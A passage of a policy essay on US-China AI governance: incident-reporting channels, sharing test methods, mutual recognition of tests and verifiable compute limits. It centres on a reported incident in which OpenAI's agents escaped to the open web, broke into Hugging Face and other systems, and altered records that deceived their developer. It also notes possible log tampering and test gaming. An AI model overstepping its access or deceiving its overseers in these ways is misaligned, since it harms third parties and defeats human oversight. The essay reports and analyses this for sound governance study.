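| 144 | 17 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer worried about its own data |
| 192 | 19 July | A monitoring tool at OpenAI raises an alert |
| 216 | 20 July | OpenAI finds evidence that its own agents did it |
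| 240 | 21 July | OpenAI says so publicly |

OpenAI had an earlier warning. Metz and Stone reported in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack* that the company's models had reached the open web by 26 May and that an internal team noticed. That was about 1,100 hours before the table begins. The agents later did much of their work inside Hugging Face within 13 hours.

### An American developer and a Chinese victim

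Suppose the same thing happened again, but an American developer's agents broke into a hosting company in Hangzhou. Even with a faster telephone line, Washington could not warn Beijing for the first nine days, because the developer itself would not yet know what its agents had done.

The Chinese company would know much sooner that somebody had broken in. If it told its government, Beijing could use the channel around hour 120 to ask whether the attack came from an American laboratory. Beijing would need to include technical details, such as the addresses and accounts the attackers used, because OpenAI read Hugging Face's announcement in July and still did not recognise its own agents. With those details, an American official could ask the few large developers to search their logs. So the channel should be used for questions from victims as well as admissions from the country responsible.

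The developer finds out about the incident at hour 216. Congress had passed no federal AI law by mid-October, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. That month the White House's Super Intelligence Force said developers must disclose incidents immediately, and it put Emil Michael, the Under Secretary of War, in charge of designing a process for this, according to Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*. Three federal agencies published voluntary practices the next day. Michael had also written the Pentagon's memo calling Anthropic a hostile company, so a laboratory on bad terms with the Pentagon may hesitate to report an incident to him.

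California's law would give the developer 15 days from discovery, until about hour 576, to report the incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services. But the law covers only "critical safety incidents". According to Mission Local, a deputy director of that office told a hearing on 10 August that the real attack "did not meet the threshold".

*When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) gives the reasons. Three of the law's four categories require actual harm. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Arnold and Llerena doubted in July that the attack met all of these conditions. METR and Redwood's findings about the altered records, published after the hearing, make it easier to argue that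 the model deceived its developer, but it is still doubtful that a break-in with such limited damage showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The New York and Illinois laws use the same definition.

If the developer reports the break-in anyway, the public cannot request the report. California can pass it to the federal government, but must first "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets, cybersecurity and national security, according to the copy of the statute at Counsel Stack. Federal officials would then have to decide whether to tell Beijing, and they would have good reason to wait if the agents had used a software flaw that nobody had fixed yet.

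The message could therefore stop at the developer, at the state office or in Washington. In July these legal duties mattered little, because OpenAI published the facts itself and said it had contacted law enforcement and other authorities. Anthropic itself also reported to the government that one of its models had accidentally filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a live State Department website in May and August.

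But voluntary reporting probably leaves gaps. California's attorney general sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that the company had publicly disclosed 27 losses of control but told investigators about more than 80. IBTimes UK notes that no court has tested this claim and that the figure does not mean there were 80 successful attacks. OpenAI replied that every major laboratory has the same problem, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*.

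### A Chinese developer and an American victim

In the reverse case, a Chinese developer is testing an unreleased model, and its agents break into a hosting company in California. The developer also finds out around hour 216 if its monitoring is no better than OpenAI's was.

China's generative AI rules would not require the company to tell anyone, because the model is unreleased. The country's general cybersecurity rules may still require a report, in which case their deadlines would matter more than anything in the AI rules. But a reporting duty written for companies that have been hacked would be awkward to apply to a company whose own software did the hacking.

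If the developer did report, it would probably notify the provincial office of the CAC or the cybersecurity centre CNCERT. Chinese officials could then get the details more easily than their American counterparts could, since few Chinese companies would refuse them. Getting the information from the CAC to Washington would be harder. The CAC has little experience of dealing with foreign officials on technical matters, as Sheehan notes, and He Lifeng, who leads the dialogue, does not supervise the CAC. The record of the military hotlines suggests that officials might also wait for their leaders to agree on a position.

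Meanwhile the American victim would see a skilled intrusion from China and very likely blame the Chinese state. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute told KQED he thought that if a foreign government had carried out the July attack on purpose, people would have called it cyber-espionage, and indictments or sanctions would probably have followed. An early message that the intrusion was an accident could prevent that.

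But state hackers could send the same message as an excuse. To be believed, the Chinese side would have to provide evidence the victim could check, such as a list of the agents' actions that matched the victim's own records. This would be harder if the agents had tampered with their logs. It would also help if the developer had stopped the agents before sending the message, because the victim could then see that the activity had ended.

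### What should count as an incident

*US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reports that in September the US side proposed an alert system for AI incidents that threaten national security. Most of the work remains, because the two governments disagree about what threatens national security and therefore about which incidents should trigger an alert. Three analysts gave VOA more usable thresholds.

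Paul Triolo proposes that the governments notify each other when an autonomous agent gains unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. The July attack would clearly require notification under this rule. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the governments to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. The July attack would not have required notification under that standard. Melanie Sisson, also at Brookings, distinguishes accidents during research from deliberate attacks, and thinks both leaders should be told quickly about an incident affecting nuclear command systems or similar infrastructure.

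These thresholds could serve as levels of one system. A break-in of the kind Triolo describes would lead to a short notice between technical staff. Harm of the kind Chan describes would bring in senior officials the same day, and any incident close to nuclear command would go directly to the countries' leaders. The contents of a notice would depend on Sisson's distinction, since the sender can offer help after an accident and evidence after a deliberate attack by criminals.

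The lowest level matters most because staff would use it regularly and know each other before a crisis. It could also produce many notices. If even a quarter of the incidents alleged in California had involved Chinese websites, Washington would have had to send Beijing about 20 notices because of a single company. Technical staff could handle that many notices, which would be too many for ministers.

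A first notice could state only when the activity began, which systems it reached, whether it has stopped, and whom to call. It would not have to name the model or explain the flaw. Arnold and Llerena suggest something similar for domestic law, with a simple notice at first and a full report once the developer has dealt with the emergency. Triolo says the channel's survival would depend on how well both sides protect the information they receive. A government would probably stop receiving notices if it used one to attack an unrepaired flaw or published one to embarrass the sender.

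Even a well-run channel between the US and China would cover only those two countries. Australia, where one of OpenAI's agents also breached a government health data portal, would have to rely on its own contacts in Washington.

### Sharing test methods safely

Exchanging test methods would require less candour, because neither side would have to admit to an accident. A good test of whether a model can hack a power station contains information about how to hack one, but some parts of the test are riskier to share than others.

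- **The aim and the pass mark.** Officials can share these freely. They say which ability worries the tester and how much of it is too much.
- **The conditions.** These include how long the model works, what tools it has, and whether its safeguards are on. They change the result a great deal and reveal almost nothing harmful.
- **The tasks.** Testers can build software with deliberate flaws, so that a solution works only on the test. In biology they can set laboratory problems with harmless microbes that call for similar skills.
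- **The transcripts.** A record of a successful attempt is the closest thing to a recipe. The tester can keep it and report only the score.

Each developer can run the other country's test on its own machines, so the model's weights never have to leave the company. If some tasks must stay secret, a government can publish a digital fingerprint of them, a short code computed from the file. The code changes if anybody edits the file. In a later dispute, an expert whom both sides accept could check the tasks against the fingerprint to confirm that nobody had swapped them.

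The July attack suggests an even safer subject to begin with: how to run a dangerous test without an accident. OpenAI found that its agents behaved worst when they had a problem that might be impossible and a lot of time and computing power to work on it. Forlini reports that the hardest 22% of tasks made up 93% of those the agents discussed on their message board. A Chinese laboratory could use that finding immediately by limiting the effort allowed on unsolved problems and watching those runs more closely. It would learn nothing about how to attack anyone, and Americans would benefit if it were more careful.

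Sheehan leans towards this kind of exchange on tests for cross-border threats, and thinks the CAC and the bodies under it would be the best counterparts. The standards committee TC260 now has a working group on AI safety and security, and uses the Framework's list of risks to guide new technical standards. A method that convinced Chinese experts could therefore become part of a standard fairly directly. On the American side, CAISI could begin by sharing its unclassified methods.

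None of this requires a new law, so it would be easy to start but also to ignore. Each government would see the other's method but not whether anybody used it, so the exchange could become a series of polite presentations. A smaller risk is that a developer would deliberately train its model to score better on a test of dangerous abilities, which is a reason to share the test conditions before the tasks.

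Biology might be a good second subject. A contributor to ChinaFile's *Are There Any Good Ideas for AI Governance?* (2026) sees a small but real chance of early agreement on screening orders for synthetic DNA, or on safeguards in models, because neither government wants a terrorist group to make a biological weapon.

### Accepting each other's results

Under mutual recognition, each country would accept tests done in the other. Graylin and colleagues heard the idea at the Shanghai conference in July, in a session on cooperation over advanced AI. The speakers borrowed from private international law, which lets courts deal with foreign contracts without requiring every country to have the same law. The two governments would keep their own rules but share a test suite, terms for describing incidents and a reporting format.

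China and the United States currently have little to gain from recognising each other's tests. China's compulsory test mostly checks for forbidden content, and few Americans would want CAISI to certify compliance with those rules. The United States has no compulsory test.

A bill from Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler could change this. It would require developers to give the NSA access to the most powerful models for 30 days before release, with a possible 30-day extension, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. But the bill has only reached committee. Gottheimer has also announced a bill that would keep Chinese open-weight models off government devices, so he is unlikely to want the NSA to accept a certificate from Shanghai.

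The two countries could still find out whether their testers get similar results. Both could download the same open-weight model, run the same 200 tasks and compare scores. If the model solves 60 tasks in Shanghai and 66 in Washington, the gap of three percentage points could easily be due to chance, given so few tasks. If it solves 60 in one place and 90 in the other, the testers are running the tests differently, and they can look for the reason together without either side exposing a secret model.

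If the two countries' testers got the same results on a public model, that would not prove that either is honest about its own country's best model. Each government has an interest in seeing its national champions pass, and neither the Shanghai AI Laboratory nor CAISI is neutral. Recognition of a tester's results would have to include a right for the other side to repeat some tests, at least on models already released, and it would have to lapse when a developer changed the model substantially.

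### Limits that the other side can check

The most ambitious design would limit development itself, for example by capping the computing power used to train a model or by pausing certain kinds of training. A developer that kept to the limit could lose its lead to a rival that secretly broke it, so each government would want proof that the other side was complying.

Compute accounting means estimating how much training a group of chips could have done. The estimate multiplies the number of chips by their speed, the share of that speed they achieve in practice, and the time. For example, 100,000 chips that can each perform 10^15 operations a second, and achieve 40% of that, together perform 4 × 10^19 useful operations a second. They would need about 29 days to reach the 10^26 operations in California's law, while 10,000 chips would need about 290 days. An observer who knew the number of chips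 could therefore rule out a large secret training run in a short period, but could not tell what the chips were doing, because the same machines can train a new model or answer customers' questions.

The method works only if the chips can be located. Graylin's contacts said that Chinese companies still train their frontier models largely on Nvidia hardware that they access through partners abroad, and Moonshot allegedly used such chips in Southeast Asia. A count of data centres in China would miss that training. A company that declared the chips honestly could also be admitting that it had got around American export controls, especially since Washington tightened the rules on remote access in November. Chinese companies would be unlikely to declare those chips without some protection from penalties, and an American administration would find that protection hard to defend in public.

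Inspectors could count chips, compare electricity use with the declared work, and read the records of what the machines ran, but they would probably learn commercial and military secrets in the process. Several people told Graylin that they would support an international standard for safety evaluation modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. But a common standard for tests is much less intrusive than a foreign inspector in a data centre, so people who support the standard might still oppose inspections. Stan reported that the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, has said that dialogue with other countries must not "drift toward global governance".

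Attested tests would reveal less, because the other government could check a result without seeing the model's weights. A secure chip would sign a record of which model file took which test and what it scored. But the signature could not show that the file was the company's best model, or that the company had no other. Compute accounting could partly fill that gap by revealing training that no declared model explained. Both governments would also have to trust the chip's maker, and Beijing would be slow to trust Nvidia, while Washington would probably take even longer to trust Huawei.

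Open-weight releases complicate all of this because other people can train the copies further, often with far less computing power than the original training took. Once a model has been released this way, a limit on its developer would come too late for that model. Bessent has complained of "dangerous" Chinese models being used for cyberattacks, according to AsiaOne. If a criminal in a third country runs such a model, its developer may not know about the attack beforehand.

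Open-weight models are the easiest to examine. American testers can measure what a published Chinese model can do without asking permission, while Chinese testers can study a closed American model only from outside, and only if the company lets them use it. A workable limit might therefore apply to the decision to publish. Both governments could require developers to test any model above a certain size, with its safeguards removed, before releasing the weights. The other side could repeat the test after the release, which would be too late to stop it but would make cheating easy to catch.

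### The four designs compared

| Design | Who must act | Can anyone compel them? | What the other side can observe | Likely failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incident channel | Developers, then one reporting office in each country | China: probably, by order, but its AI rules do not clearly cover internal tests. US: hardly, since federal reporting is voluntary and the state thresholds are high | Whether anyone answers, and attacks on its own networks | Nobody knows in time, or officials decide to stay silent |
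| Exchange of test methods | CAISI and the intelligence agencies; CAC, TC260 and research institutes | Yes, since governments control most of the bodies involved | The method, but not its use | Presentations that change nothing |
| Mutual recognition | Testers and regulators, with developers giving access | China: yes, if regulators want it. US: only with a new law | Results, and repeat tests of released models | Lenient testers, or no legal requirement for the results to meet |
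| Verified limits | Developers, data centres and chip suppliers, including some abroad | China: largely at home, less so abroad. US: only with a new law, apart from export controls | Chips and electricity use, if it gets access | Hidden computing power, or copies of open models |

Washington has little power over companies, but its June order to Anthropic showed that it has some. The order forced the company to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks, CNA reports. But export controls are a clumsy way to keep a promise about training inside the United States.

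### Objections to an agreement

Beijing's idea of AI safety includes ideological control, so talks could legitimise content rules that the United States opposes. Graylin and colleagues include this point in the case against engagement. If the incident form included a category for "harmful content", Chinese officials could also use it to report a dissident's AI-generated video and ask for help finding its author.

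The best protection against appearing to endorse Chinese censorship is for the texts to name the harms they cover, such as break-ins, weapons and physical damage, and avoid an undefined promise to cooperate on "AI safety". Test suites can also exclude questions about politics. This won't stop Chinese officials from citing the talks as approval of their whole system, and American officials would have to be willing to contradict them in public. That risk seems tolerable for the sake of keeping the talks going. It is a stronger argument against mutual recognition, because an American agency might end up endorsing a regulator whose main business is censorship.

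**The Chinese government does not represent everyone in China.** Wang argues that negotiators who treat its priorities as the full range of Chinese concerns will strengthen the system that silences the rest. She is right that the system silences them, but ordinary Chinese people would not necessarily lose from the narrower designs. For example, a warning that stops an AI agent from shutting down a hospital in Wuhan would help the patients there, regardless of who negotiated it.

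Her objection is stronger for concerns that are never raised in the talks. One ChinaFile contributor pictures AI governance as a pyramid, with frontier risks at the tip and jobs, inequality and mental health at the base. An incident channel would not help a worker who loses his job to AI. American negotiators could at least meet independent Chinese researchers, including those abroad, and publish Chinese versions of what they sign. Another contributor observes that citizens everywhere have little say in these conversations, so the objection partly applies to Washington too.

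**An agreement may not bind American companies.** A president can promise that developers will report incidents, but his signature alone does not require them to. The June executive order and the September accord are also voluntary, so Chinese negotiators could reasonably ask what they would get from an agreement.

Washington could promise only what it can deliver. It can commit its own agencies to respond on the channel, share what they learn and explain how they test. Promises about companies can wait for Congress to legislate, and several proposals exist. Anthropic's draft bill would require the largest developers to report major safety incidents to the Commerce Department, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). State courts could also impose requirements on companies. California is suing OpenAI under ordinary law on public nuisance and unfair competition.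 The penalties it seeks, $2,500 for each violation, would have little effect on the company, but it is also asking for an injunction, which could require OpenAI to change how it tests.

**Washington could trade real concessions for goodwill.** In Shanghai, Graylin most often heard requests to take companies off American sanctions and export-control lists. Huawei was not part of this, since it regards its own listing as permanent. Sceptics say delisting companies would give Chinese firms real capability in return for a friendlier mood. Critics cited by ChinaFile expect Beijing to use safety talks mainly as a pretext for complaining about export controls.

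Graylin agrees with the sceptics about Beijing's motives but thinks they are wrong about the consequences. He would conditionally remove a few less sensitive companies from the US export restriction lists, because Washington could reverse the step and would gain a new way to check Chinese conduct. His argument is only partly convincing, since Washington can't take back the chips a company bought while it was off the list. A fairer trade would exchange like for like, such as incident notices or test methods, so that neither side would lose much if the other stopped. But Beijing would have less reason to take part, which may be why it keeps bringing up the lists.

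### The case for acting at home first

Sheehan believes the most important steps for now will be domestic, and that neither country is likely to act on the basis "We do X because you've promised to do it too". The Hugging Face case supports his view. In both versions, the information could fail to leave the country because the developer did not know what its agents were doing or had no clear duty to tell anyone. An agreement between the governments would not fix either problem.

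Domestic rules are useful even without the other country's cooperation. Americans would benefit from knowing when an American model escapes, even if Beijing never sent a notice. Arnold and Llerena would extend reporting to models that companies use only internally, and to serious failures that have not yet hurt anyone. Such a rule would have applied in late May, when OpenAI's staff first saw the models reach the web. Arnold and Llerena would also let officials share reports more freely with the people able to act on them. The equivalent change in China would be a duty to report accidents with unreleased models.

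The usual objection is that a country acting alone will slow its own companies and help its rival. This is a serious objection to limits on training, but a much weaker one to requiring a short report. Some companies even say they want stricter rules. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* describes one such request, which came after the July attack, an incident the state's law did not cover.

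Delay is the more realistic problem. Eleven AI bills cleared committee in the House of Representatives over the summer, including one with rules on incident reporting and outside audits, but none had reached the floor by 17 September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). A federal law could also give officials less information than they get now if it replaced the state rules with weaker ones. Anthropic's draft would override some state laws on incident reporting.

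The two governments can name the offices at each end of the channel and hold an exercise without waiting for these laws. A sensible first exercise would start at hour 120, when the victim knows that an AI agent has broken in but nobody yet knows whose it is.
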